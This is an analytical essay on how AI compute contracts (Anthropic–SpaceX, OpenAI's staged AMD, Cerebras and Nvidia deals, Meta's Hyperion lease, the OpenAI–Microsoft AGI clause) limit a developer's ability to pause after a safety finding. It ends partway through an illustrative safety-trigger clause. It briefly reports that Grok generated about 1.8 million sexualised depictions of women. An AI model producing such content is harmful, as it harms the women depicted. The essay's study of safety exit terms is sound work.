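If the market rent for these machines rises 20% after the lock-ins end, SpaceX can give notice and ask for about $3.7 billion a month. Anthropic then has 90 days to accept or find replacements in the same tight market. If the rent falls 20%, Anthropic can give notice and ask to pay about $2.5 billion a month. A contract that nominally runs into 2029 therefore fixes the price only about 90 days ahead, and Anthropic can leave early but cannot count on keeping the machines.

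Other customers seem to want SpaceX's chips. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk said on 28 November that Google was interested in renting more, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity*. As with Anthropic's contract, either side can end Google's, with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. Musk has also said that rents for large linked clusters are rising, though his company rents them out.

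SpaceX can give notice from January, and a sudden exit would hurt Anthropic. If the unnamed customer is Anthropic, it paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter, roughly half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power may be smaller, since short-term capacity costs more. Much of the capacity that might replace it depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, and Anthropic expects to pay for nearly all of this conditional capacity after September 2027.

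SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue if it ended the contract without another customer ready, and that protects Anthropic more than the contract does. Musk also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" in a post on X, according to *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX?* (2026). But a post is weak assurance, particularly from a competitor who has also claimed a right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI does harm. SpaceX makes the rival model Grok, and it told the SEC that it could use the capacity for its own models.

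If Anthropic exited, the machines would therefore probably keep running, as they would under a sublease, perhaps for Google or for Grok. Anthropic would have no say in what SpaceX ran on them.

Unconfirmed notes from a meeting with analysts circulated on X on 11 November. According to the notes, Anthropic said it would not extend the SpaceX deal beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite. A week later he said publicly that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted much more. TecnoAndroid's *Elon Musk* then described a narrower claim in a note to investors: Anthropic might not renew a cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips, and SpaceX was already offering them to others for early 2027.

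These accounts may all be partly true. The H200 is an older Nvidia chip, and Anthropic could give up a cluster of them while renting more of the newer ones. Both companies also have a reason to sound ready to end the contract just before either is allowed to. In mid-November Infobae knew of no cancellation notice, and under the October terms neither side could give one until January.

### The $213.8 billion that may never start

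In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion. Of this, about $213.8 billion, or 24%, was in arrangements that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions such as the supplier obtaining money, buildings or regulatory approval. Anthropic did not say how much was terminable and how much conditional.

The conditions mostly concern whether a supplier can deliver. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract if Lambda doesn't secure its building lease in time. Nscale must use its best efforts to raise money, and it bills Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. The AMD deal depends on agreed terms for pricing, financing and other matters.

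Anthropic cannot use conditions like these as it could use a break point. If it finds a serious safety problem after Lambda has signed its lease, that condition no longer offers a way out of the contract. And if lenders lose confidence in data centres, several suppliers could fail at once, perhaps when Anthropic badly needs the capacity. Musk claimed on 25 October that companies with no substantial income besides AI data centres had almost entirely lost access to debt markets. He competes with those companies, so his claim is not enough on its own, but Anthropic gave investors a similar, milder warning.

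The $213.8 billion does not seem to include much of the SpaceXAI money. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, but SpaceXAI's fees for July to September 2027 alone would come to $9.3 billion if Anthropic kept the contract. Anthropic either counted those fees elsewhere or did not expect to pay them. Adding $120.5 billion to $213.8 billion would therefore give only a guess at how much Anthropic can avoid paying.

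Anthropic has also begun to stage some of its spending. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide sites, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips separately. It secures the building space early and delays committing to chips until its needs are "more certain". That delay could leave time to gather safety evidence as well as sales forecasts. But it applies only to chips that Anthropic has not yet ordered, and the company has already begun signing leases. Payments under one five-year lease come to $125.2 billion before interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

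### Why the published totals differ

News outlets gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments within a few weeks. Most of the difference comes from which contracts they counted.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475bn | Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* | Computing services from Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, without chip leases |
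| $518bn | CNA | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and AMD, at the amounts in the earlier draft |
| $542bn to $567bn | UA.News, relaying Fortune | $417bn of agreements, plus $125bn to $150bn of capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $782bn to $807bn | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the October prospectus |
| $895.4bn | Cape Fear Advisors | Anthropic's own total on 2 November |
| $900.9bn | IBTimes UK | Anthropic's own total on 10 November |

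Most of these figures reconcile. The six service contracts total $475.8 billion at the October amounts. Adding $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $20 billion for AMD and up to $150 billion for the later capacity brings the total to as much as $807 billion. MarketWatch reached the same maximum. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against reading it as a fixed debt, since it mixes firm promises with possible spending.

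The $518 billion is the total for six partners in the September draft. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion, or about 80%, which matches the share Reuters reported as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

The agreements behind the $417 billion figure are harder to date. UA.News puts them at the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports minimum commitments of only about $55 billion at that point. Since the agreements begin in 2026 and 2027, Anthropic probably signed most of them after the end of 2025.

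Anthropic's own totals are the best measure of the contracts' size because they include deals that the October prospectus did not describe. They leave out another $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A better estimate of what Anthropic could not avoid paying is $681.6 billion, the November total minus the $213.8 billion. Even that may be too high if it includes SpaceXAI fees that Anthropic can escape by giving notice.

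### Customers can leave sooner

Anthropic's customers have much better exit terms than Anthropic does. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It expected to pay $69.8 billion on its commitments in the year to September 2027, more than six times as much.

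Current sales would just about cover that, though Anthropic has other costs. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a pace of about $68 billion a year. At the end of September, before the share sale, the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most and expects it to need more compute than it has ordered. The danger comes later, once suppliers have delivered the capacity, when Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year.

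Suppose a bad safety finding led Anthropic to withdraw models that earn half its revenue. At the third-quarter pace, it would lose about $34 billion a year. Ending the SpaceXAI agreements would save about $37 billion a year after the notice period, enough to cover the loss. Without the right to end them, Anthropic would have to find nearly all of that money elsewhere, because the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would not shrink. The SpaceXAI break right therefore makes it more affordable for Anthropic to act on such a finding, even if it never uses the right for that purpose.

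Customers' freedom to cut their spending also helps safety, because it gives Anthropic a strong reason to fix flaws in its models. A business that reads about a flaw can reduce its use the same day. But Anthropic has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for minimum spending they cannot cancel. These contracts would make Anthropic's income more secure and shift some of its lock-in to customers, who know less than it does about how its models behave. A customer who wants the discount could ask for a right to leave, or to switch models without penalty, if later tests turn out badly.

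## OpenAI's staged chip deals and Meta's short lease

OpenAI has a deal with the chip designer AMD for six gigawatts of processors but has committed to buying only the first gigawatt. Anthropic has no such freedom in its deals with Google or Amazon. However, OpenAI also receives AMD shares as it buys more, which makes stopping more expensive than it would be under the purchase terms alone.

Meta instead got its flexibility from a short lease. It will rent a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana for four years at a time. In return, it has promised to compensate the site's investors if it leaves and the site has lost value.

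### AMD's shares for OpenAI

A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. In October 2025 AMD issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the SEC. The shares are almost free, so the important question is how many will vest, meaning how many OpenAI will earn the right to buy.

The first portion of OpenAI's warrant for AMD shares vests once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the whole warrant vests only if OpenAI buys six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets ending at $600. Even then, OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant. It loses the right to any shares it has not earned by 5 October 2030.

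At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. AMD has not published the size of each portion. If the last portion is a sixth of the total, OpenAI would receive shares worth $16 billion for completing the sixth gigawatt.

Both companies gain from each stage. AMD sells chips, and its shareholders give up the largest rewards only if their shares have risen a long way. OpenAI in effect gets a discount, and the two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a discount for tax purposes. They also wrote in the warrant that it serves "as an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases".

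None of the conditions AMD disclosed concerns safety. The public copy of the warrant omits the detailed schedules, so the technical conditions could include a safety test. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI describes the conditions as technical and commercial milestones it must reach for the deployments to go ahead.

The warrant could lead OpenAI to keep buying chips when it would otherwise stop. Suppose OpenAI is about to order another gigawatt when tests reveal a serious fault in its models. It expects to lose customers, and therefore to lose $4 billion on the new chips. But the order would also vest shares worth $6 billion, so buying would still leave OpenAI $2 billion ahead.

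The incentive is strongest just before a portion vests. If OpenAI had already bought nine-tenths of that gigawatt, buying the last tenth would earn it the full $6 billion.

Giving up $6 billion of shares affects OpenAI's decision just as a $6 billion break fee would, but it is easier to survive because OpenAI doesn't have to pay anyone. With a break fee, OpenAI would have to find the cash, perhaps just after a safety problem had driven customers away.

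OpenAI's incentive to keep buying chips also depends on AMD's share price. A finding that alarmed people about AI in general would probably lower the price, leaving OpenAI with less to lose by stopping its purchases. A fault in OpenAI's models alone might barely affect AMD's shares, so the incentive would remain.

Under the warrant, OpenAI earns shares when it or approved third parties buy chips, whether or not OpenAI runs them. So it could withdraw a model and still earn shares, but it would then have a reason to use the idle chips, as a take-or-pay customer would.

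OpenAI is in a better position than a buyer with a take-or-pay contract for all six gigawatts because, as far as AMD has disclosed, it would owe nothing for the five gigawatts it has not firmly ordered. But under the disclosed terms, a one-year pause would leave OpenAI one year less to earn the remaining AMD shares. The companies could make the stages more useful for safety by extending the 2030 deadline whenever OpenAI pauses purchases because of a safety finding.

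AMD has since used the same method with Meta, another large buyer. It issued Meta a warrant in February 2026, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026).

### Cerebras and Nvidia

Cerebras makes AI chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it for more than $20 billion, with an option on another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cerebras is to deliver the first 750 megawatts in equal parts from 2026 to 2028.

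OpenAI also received a warrant for 33,445,026 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, according to Cerebras' *424B4* (2026), the final prospectus for its share sale. The warrant vests fully only if OpenAI buys two gigawatts, which is the firm order plus the whole option. OpenAI would therefore give up shares if it left the option unused, whereas a buyer normally loses nothing by doing so.

At the offering price of $185, the full warrant was worth about $6.2 billion. If the optional capacity costs as much per megawatt as the firm order, two gigawatts would cost more than $53 billion, so the shares are worth a discount of up to about 12%. That discount would probably not outweigh a finding that destroyed demand for OpenAI's models, but it could change a close decision.

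OpenAI has also lent Cerebras $1 billion. It charges 6% interest, which it waives if Cerebras repays the loan in computing capacity, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. Cerebras lists a fall in OpenAI's demand among the main risks to its business, so OpenAI would weaken a company that owes it money if it cut its orders.

The contract also makes Cerebras more dependent on OpenAI by stopping it from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's named competitors, a restriction Cerebras disclosed in the *Risk Factors* of its registration statement. With fewer possible customers, Cerebras has more reason to charge for an exit right. But OpenAI can end some or all of the deal if Cerebras delivers late or its systems perform poorly, according to Claw Times, a small news site.

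Nvidia planned to invest cash in OpenAI instead of using a warrant. US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) described the plan, announced by the companies in September 2025, in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI would acquire at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia computing power, and Nvidia would gradually invest $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. Spread evenly over 10 gigawatts, that would be $10 billion for each gigawatt.

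Investing in stages protects Nvidia, which could keep the rest of its money if OpenAI stopped building. A safety pause would therefore also interrupt OpenAI's funding. Warren quotes a Wall Street Journal article that questioned whether OpenAI could pay for a separate $300 billion Oracle contract if Nvidia's investment fell through. A pause in one deal could leave OpenAI short of money for another.

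| Deal | Size | What OpenAI receives as it continues | Known triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 1 GW firm, up to 6 GW | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Purchases, AMD's share price, technical and commercial conditions |
| Cerebras | 750 MW firm, up to 2 GW | Up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares | Purchases |
| Nvidia (2025 plan) | At least 10 GW | $100bn of investment | Deployment |

Unlike the clause on artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, none of these known triggers depends on a finding about AI.

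### OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI had about $665 billion in purchase commitments, mostly for computing, according to reporting by The Information relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. It had no debt and spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, because other companies build and own most of what it uses.

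Two months earlier, Warren had put OpenAI's commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. That figure probably includes stages that OpenAI can decline, such as the last five gigawatts from AMD. The two totals may also differ in which deals they count and how they value them, so OpenAI may not be able to avoid all of the $735 billion difference.

The staged chip deals are probably a small part of the $665 billion. Warren lists commitments of $250 billion to Microsoft and $300 billion to Oracle. If the total includes both in full, $115 billion is left for all other suppliers. Being free to stop buying AMD chips would then do little to help OpenAI if a safety finding cut the revenue it needs to pay Microsoft and Oracle.

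Suppliers and their lenders would bear much of the loss if OpenAI could leave early. OpenAI's partners have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, according to a Financial Times report that Warren cites. Microsoft is unusual because it also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when Warren wrote. It might forgive some payments to protect that stake, but OpenAI would have to negotiate for this and could not demand it.

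### Meta's four-year lease

Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana data centre, and Meta owns the other 20%, according to Meta (2025). They share the development costs in the same proportions. Meta is managing the construction and will rent the whole campus.

Each property has its own four-year lease, which Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total, according to Meta's *Form 10-Q* for the first quarter of 2026. The leases begin in 2029, and their first terms commit Meta to about $12.31 billion in rent. Because the leases are separate, Meta may be able to give up part of the campus and keep the rest.

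Leases for the largest data-centre tenants typically run for at least 10 years, according to Bisnow, a property news outlet, so Meta's four-year first terms are short. But Meta signed in 2025 and its first chance to leave comes when those terms end in about 2033, more than seven years later. Anthropic can leave SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A construction delay may not help Meta either, because it must pay the full rent even if the buildings are late, in return for credits that it recovers gradually, according to findvalue23 in *Study*, an investment newsletter.

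Meta says the short terms give it flexibility as its AI needs change. It also has a financial motive. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the arrangement keeps the project's debt off Meta's books. The newsletter adds that dividing 20 years into four-year terms stops ratings agencies from classifying the lease as debt. Neither reason concerns safety, but once a contract includes a break point, the company can use it for any purpose.

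### The price of leaving Hyperion

A data centre built for one tenant may be worth much less when that tenant leaves. Meta therefore gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover any fall in the site's value below a stated threshold. The thresholds for all the properties add up to about $28 billion at first and decline over time. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease during the first 16 years, and certain other conditions are met, the most it pays is:

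payment = threshold − fair value at that time

If the fair value is above the threshold, Meta pays nothing. In the following invented example, Meta leaves the whole site in 2033, when the threshold has fallen to $24 billion.

| Fair value of the site | Meta's payment |
|---|---|
| $26bn | $0 |
| $20bn | $4bn |
| $10bn | $14bn |

Meta's cost of leaving therefore depends on how much other companies want the site. If Meta found a fault only in its own models, its rivals would still need data centres and it could probably leave cheaply. If researchers found a danger common to all advanced AI, many companies might give up capacity at once. The site's value would then fall, and leaving would cost Meta most when the whole industry had reason to stop.

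A large exit payment does not necessarily keep Meta in the lease, because Meta may have to pay later anyway. Suppose the site is worth $10 billion in 2033 and leaving then would cost Meta $14 billion. Renewing for four years would cost $12 billion in rent. If the threshold has fallen to $20 billion by 2037 and the site is still worth $10 billion, leaving then would cost another $10 billion under the guarantee, for a total of $22 billion. Leaving in 2033 would save $8 billion, so Meta should stay only if it expects more than $8 billion of value from using the site.

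Without the guarantee, leaving would have saved Meta the full $12 billion of rent. The guarantee reduces that saving by $4 billion because the payment would be that much smaller if Meta waited. If the site's value fell by $4 billion over the same period, to $6 billion, the payment in 2037 would still be $14 billion and the guarantee would give Meta no reason to delay. The guarantee discourages Meta from leaving only when Meta expects the payment to shrink, however large it is now.

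Meta disclosed that it cannot direct decisions about finding new tenants or selling the properties, so it has little control over the site's value after it leaves. If the site is worth less than the threshold, a better tenant mainly reduces Meta's payment and does little for the other owners, so they may not search hard for one. The rules for calculating fair value could therefore change Meta's payment by billions of dollars.

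Bloomberg reported that the guarantee helped start a bidding war among lenders. The planned debt was $26 billion, slightly less than the initial $28 billion threshold. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025).

In July 2026 Meta and BlackRock announced a similar project, a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas, with a four-year first lease and four options to extend, according to Meta (2026). The debt is $12.5 billion and the guarantee starts at about $13 billion. At both sites, the initial guarantee would roughly cover the debt even if the property became worthless.

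Lenders will finance a data centre that the tenant can leave, as long as the tenant bears most of the risk that the site loses value. Meta is still better off than it would be with a fixed 20-year lease at Hyperion, which would cost about $62 billion at the initial rent. If Meta left after four years and the site were worthless, it would pay $12.31 billion in rent and up to $28 billion under the guarantee, or about $40 billion in total. The actual maximum would be lower because the threshold will have declined by then.

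As with the guarantee, the amount Meta owes under its contract with a cloud company depends partly on demand from others. Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity over five years, but the amount can fall if the supplier sells that capacity to other customers. The supplier has little reason to look for them, though, unless they would pay more than Meta or the contract requires it to try.

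Most of Meta's contracts are less flexible. At the end of March 2026 it had $237.67 billion of non-cancellable commitments, largely for cloud capacity, data centres and equipment. It added about $24 billion in April.

### Who pays for newer chips

A data centre usually outlasts several generations of chips, so a buyer may want to replace the hardware long before its lease ends. OpenAI's deal with AMD allows for this. AMD says the deal starts with the MI450 and extends to future generations. Later chips in AMD's Instinct range also count towards the warrant, so OpenAI can move to newer AMD chips and keep earning shares, but it would earn none by switching to another manufacturer.

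At Hyperion, the $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment, but not for chips. Meta can presumably choose and replace the chips without renegotiating the lease, though new ones may need more electricity and cooling than the building can supply. Jake Owen, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, writes in *Pop goes the compute* (2026) that racks of current AI chips can draw up to 200 kilowatts, more than ten times the average. He warns that tenants may leave buildings that cannot be adapted.

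Construction contracts usually deal with such changes through a variation clause, which lets the client alter what it ordered. The two sides often disagree about whether an upgrade is a variation or a new project, and they may also disagree about the price. Some contracts cap the total value of unpriced changes, and once changes reach that cap, the contractor can refuse more until the client agrees a price. Owen says this can leave a developer "held to ransom", because it needs the upgrade and has almost no way to penalize the delay.

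Such a dispute can also make it harder for the client to leave. Private clients sometimes negotiate a right to terminate for convenience, but contractors increasingly try to make it conditional on payment for outstanding variations. A client that wanted to cancel a project after a bad safety finding might first have to settle a payment dispute over cooling equipment. When a project is cancelled, clients want to pay the cost of closing the site plus a modest share of the contractor's lost profit, while contractors want to recover their full investment and all their losses.

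Owen recommends naming the likely upgrades in the original contract so both sides expect them. For larger expansions, he suggests a framework agreement that fixes prices and standards in advance. The client would order each phase separately, perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts at a time, and could pause between phases. This framework resembles OpenAI's deal with AMD, but its stages are much smaller and the client would not lose shares by stopping.

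A newer chip will rarely fix a safety problem, because the fault usually lies in the model or in how people use it. Another of Owen's suggestions, which could be more useful, is a contract that lets the owner convert AI halls to other uses, at prices agreed in advance, if it uses less than 50% of the capacity for a set period. Owen had a fall in demand in mind, but a long safety pause would also meet that condition. The owner would still lose money on idle AI chips, but it could earn something from the building without switching the AI back on.

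## Contract terms triggered by a finding about the AI

The computing contracts seem to have no term that depends on a finding about the AI itself, but OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had one. If OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most paid work better than people do, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies changed the term several times after 2019 and appear to have dropped it in April 2026, before OpenAI had ever used it.

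### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to the programmer Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board, then six people, would decide when it had "attained AGI". VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

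The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 charter, which promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity. Unlike most exit rights, which let a buyer stop paying, the clause let the supplier stop supplying, apparently to keep the most powerful systems under a board that had made that promise.

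Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company agreed to it in 2019 because it was so far behind on AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism. The risk grew as Microsoft came to rely on OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reports. He called the investment a "one-way door", an irreversible decision, because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. Under the clause, OpenAI's board could decide how long that investment kept paying off.

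A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, according to documents described by The Information and quoted by Willison. This protected Microsoft much better, since OpenAI could not invoke the clause until then. But profit is a poor measure of what a system can do, and whether a system passed the test would depend on how well it sold rather than how dangerous it was.

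Microsoft still worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too soon. Nadella dismissed such self-declared milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft could have sued over a declaration made in bad faith, but the case might have taken years. It could apply pressure sooner because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit arm. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft withheld that approval to get the clause removed.

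OpenAI and Microsoft compromised in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and gained rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not define that phrase in the announcement.

Six months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies removed most of what still depended on AGI.

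| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Direct access to OpenAI's models for outside developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
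| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced the change in matching statements that do not mention AGI. They wrote that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the clause was gone. They are probably right about the payments and the exclusive rights, but part of the clause may still apply to the research rights until 2030.

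By then both companies had good reasons to give up the clause. OpenAI had agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so selling only through Microsoft's cloud had become a disadvantage. OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud and a cap on its payments to Microsoft, reportedly $38 billion. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, and a declaration could no longer end OpenAI's payments to it early.

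The clause had existed partly to benefit people outside the two companies, but they got nothing in exchange. The parties to a contract can usually agree to delete any term, including one that protects other people.

### What the AGI clause lacked as a trigger

A trigger based on a finding has five parts: what someone must find, who makes the finding, what evidence they may see, what happens as a result, and who benefits. The AGI clause had weaknesses in all five.

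The 2019 definition left too much to argue about. Lawyers could dispute which work counts as economically valuable, how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need, and whether a system outperforms people if it is cheaper but makes more mistakes. A finding of AGI is also the wrong trigger for safety terms, because a system far short of AGI might still help someone attack a hospital's computers.

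At first, OpenAI's own board decided whether the company had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) describes this power as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights. Later, having a panel verify the declaration made a false one harder, but as OpenAI described the process, the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make. That was reasonable for AGI, since OpenAI stood to gain by declaring it. The revenue share was reportedly about 20%, so on annual revenue of $50 billion, a verified declaration would save OpenAI about $10 billion. A finding that a model is dangerous costs the developer money, so the developer might never report one to such a panel.

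The companies also left unclear what evidence the panel would see. When they announced the panel, they did not explain how it would work or which definition it would use, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out. In February 2026 they said the contractual definition and process had not changed, but they published neither. A panel that saw only the test results OpenAI selected would have been a weak check on OpenAI.

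The consequences of declaring AGI became milder over time. Under the original terms, Microsoft would have had no licence to the AGI system, so any borderline declaration would probably have ended in court. Under the 2025 agreement, Microsoft would keep its access to models and products and lose only some of its other rights, which gave it less reason to contest a declaration.

The April terms replaced the finding with an end date and a payment cap, both of which an accountant can check. At $10 billion a year, OpenAI would reach the reported $38 billion cap in just under four years, close to the 2030 end date. Both companies can plan around that timing, but the payments no longer depend on what the AI can do.

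### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

Ten days after that amendment became public, news outlets were discussing another trigger based on what an AI does. Anthropic had just announced that it would rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserves "the right to reclaim the compute" if their AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes both posts.

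No filed contract is known to contain this right. The press release did not include it, and neither Fortune (2026) nor Euronews (2026) could establish whether it was in the contract. SpaceX told regulators that it did not have to file its agreements with Anthropic. The exit term known from the companies' prospectuses is a right to terminate on 90 days' notice, which requires no finding about harm.

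Musk did not say what counts as harm, who would judge it or what evidence they would use. Willison presumes that Musk would decide for himself, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX would gain from a finding of harm whenever it had a more profitable use for the machines. If applied evenly, the standard might also cover SpaceX's own model, Grok. Euronews reports that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women over nine days in early 2026, which led to investigations in Europe, Asia and the United States.

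Once the lock-ins end in early 2027, SpaceX can give notice for any reason, so a right to reclaim the computers would matter only before then or if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days. Later in May, Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting them back, saying SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Without an agreed definition of harm, outsiders would struggle to tell whether SpaceX was reclaiming the computers because of harm or for commercial reasons.

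Still, a supplier's right to cut off a dangerous system could stop a developer that wants to carry on, which a buyer's exit right can't do. For that to protect the public, someone other than the supplier would have to make the finding that the system is dangerous, and the supplier would have to keep the machines from running another system that is just as dangerous.

### When the contract is silent

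A buyer whose contract has no safety trigger has to rely on general contract law, or on broader clauses written for other emergencies. New safety evidence alone would rarely release the buyer under either.

A force majeure clause excuses a party when an outside event, such as a war or flood, prevents it from doing what it promised. English and American courts apply this excuse only if the parties wrote it into their contract, and New York courts read the wording narrowly. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the tenant of a roller-skating rink could no longer get the liability insurance that its lease required. New York's highest court held the tenant to the lease, partly because the force majeure clause did not mention insurance.

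A clause that lists wars, floods and strikes would probably not cover a failed safety test. The event usually has to be outside the party's control, which is hard for a developer to show when it trained the model and then chose to pause it. A failed test also doesn't prevent the developer from paying for computers, even if it now has little use for them.

Courts apply the rule of frustration even when the contract does not mention it. The rule ends the parties' duties if a later event that neither caused destroys the basic purpose of the deal. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, and the procession did not take place on the planned days. The Court of Appeal decided the man did not have to pay the rest of the rent, because both sides had understood the procession to be the point of the hire.

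Courts are much less willing to release parties from long commercial leases. The European Medicines Agency had a 25-year lease with no break clause on offices in London's Canary Wharf when Brexit forced it to move to Amsterdam. The High Court ruled in 2019 that Brexit had not frustrated the lease, and the agency later sublet the offices.

An AI developer would usually have a weaker case than the agency. It could run another model on the machines or sublease them, and after years of public warnings about AI, it would have trouble claiming that a dangerous model was a surprise. A judge would ask why it had not negotiated an exit. Even a government order against releasing the model might not help, because it wouldn't forbid renting computers.

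A material adverse change (or material adverse effect) clause is another term that the parties have to write themselves. It appears mostly in mergers and loans. In a merger, it lets the buyer refuse to complete the purchase if the target company's business suffers badly after signing. The leading example is *Akorn v. Fresenius*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 2018.

Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed in 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings then collapsed. Anonymous letters alleged problems with its drug testing, and investigators working for Fresenius found serious faults in how Akorn kept its laboratory data. A Delaware court let Fresenius terminate the deal, the first time one had released a buyer because of a material adverse effect.

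The Akorn ruling set a high bar, requiring damage that would matter over years rather than months. Akorn's contract also left most industry-wide risks with Fresenius unless they hurt Akorn disproportionately. Under similar wording, a danger common to all advanced AI might not count, although that is when a buyer would most want to leave. The test also considers only damage to a business, so a profitable model that endangers the public might not give the buyer a way out. A merger clause protects the buyer only until the purchase closes, whereas a computing contract may have years left to run when the safety evidence arrives.

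For AI buyers, the court's finding on Akorn's false assurances may be more useful than its finding on the company's falling earnings. Akorn had promised that it complied with drug regulations, and the court estimated that the faults behind that broken promise would reduce the company's value by about $900 million, or 21%. This gave Fresenius a separate ground for leaving the deal. A company buying AI software could ask the supplier to promise that its safety results are accurate and complete, and ask for a right to leave if they are not. Even without that term, courts can often undo a contract that a supplier won through a serious false statement. Evidence that the supplier had lied about its tests might therefore release a buyer, even though new evidence that a model is dangerous seldom would.

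### An illustrative safety trigger

The terms below are invented for illustration. A developer pays a cloud company $2 billion a year for computing power, and the contract has four years left.

1. The trigger is a failed test that both companies named when they signed. For example, a model fails if it completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than one run in ten with its safeguards on. The companies could copy a threshold from the developer's own safety policy, but they should fix the wording, because the developer can rewrite its policy later.
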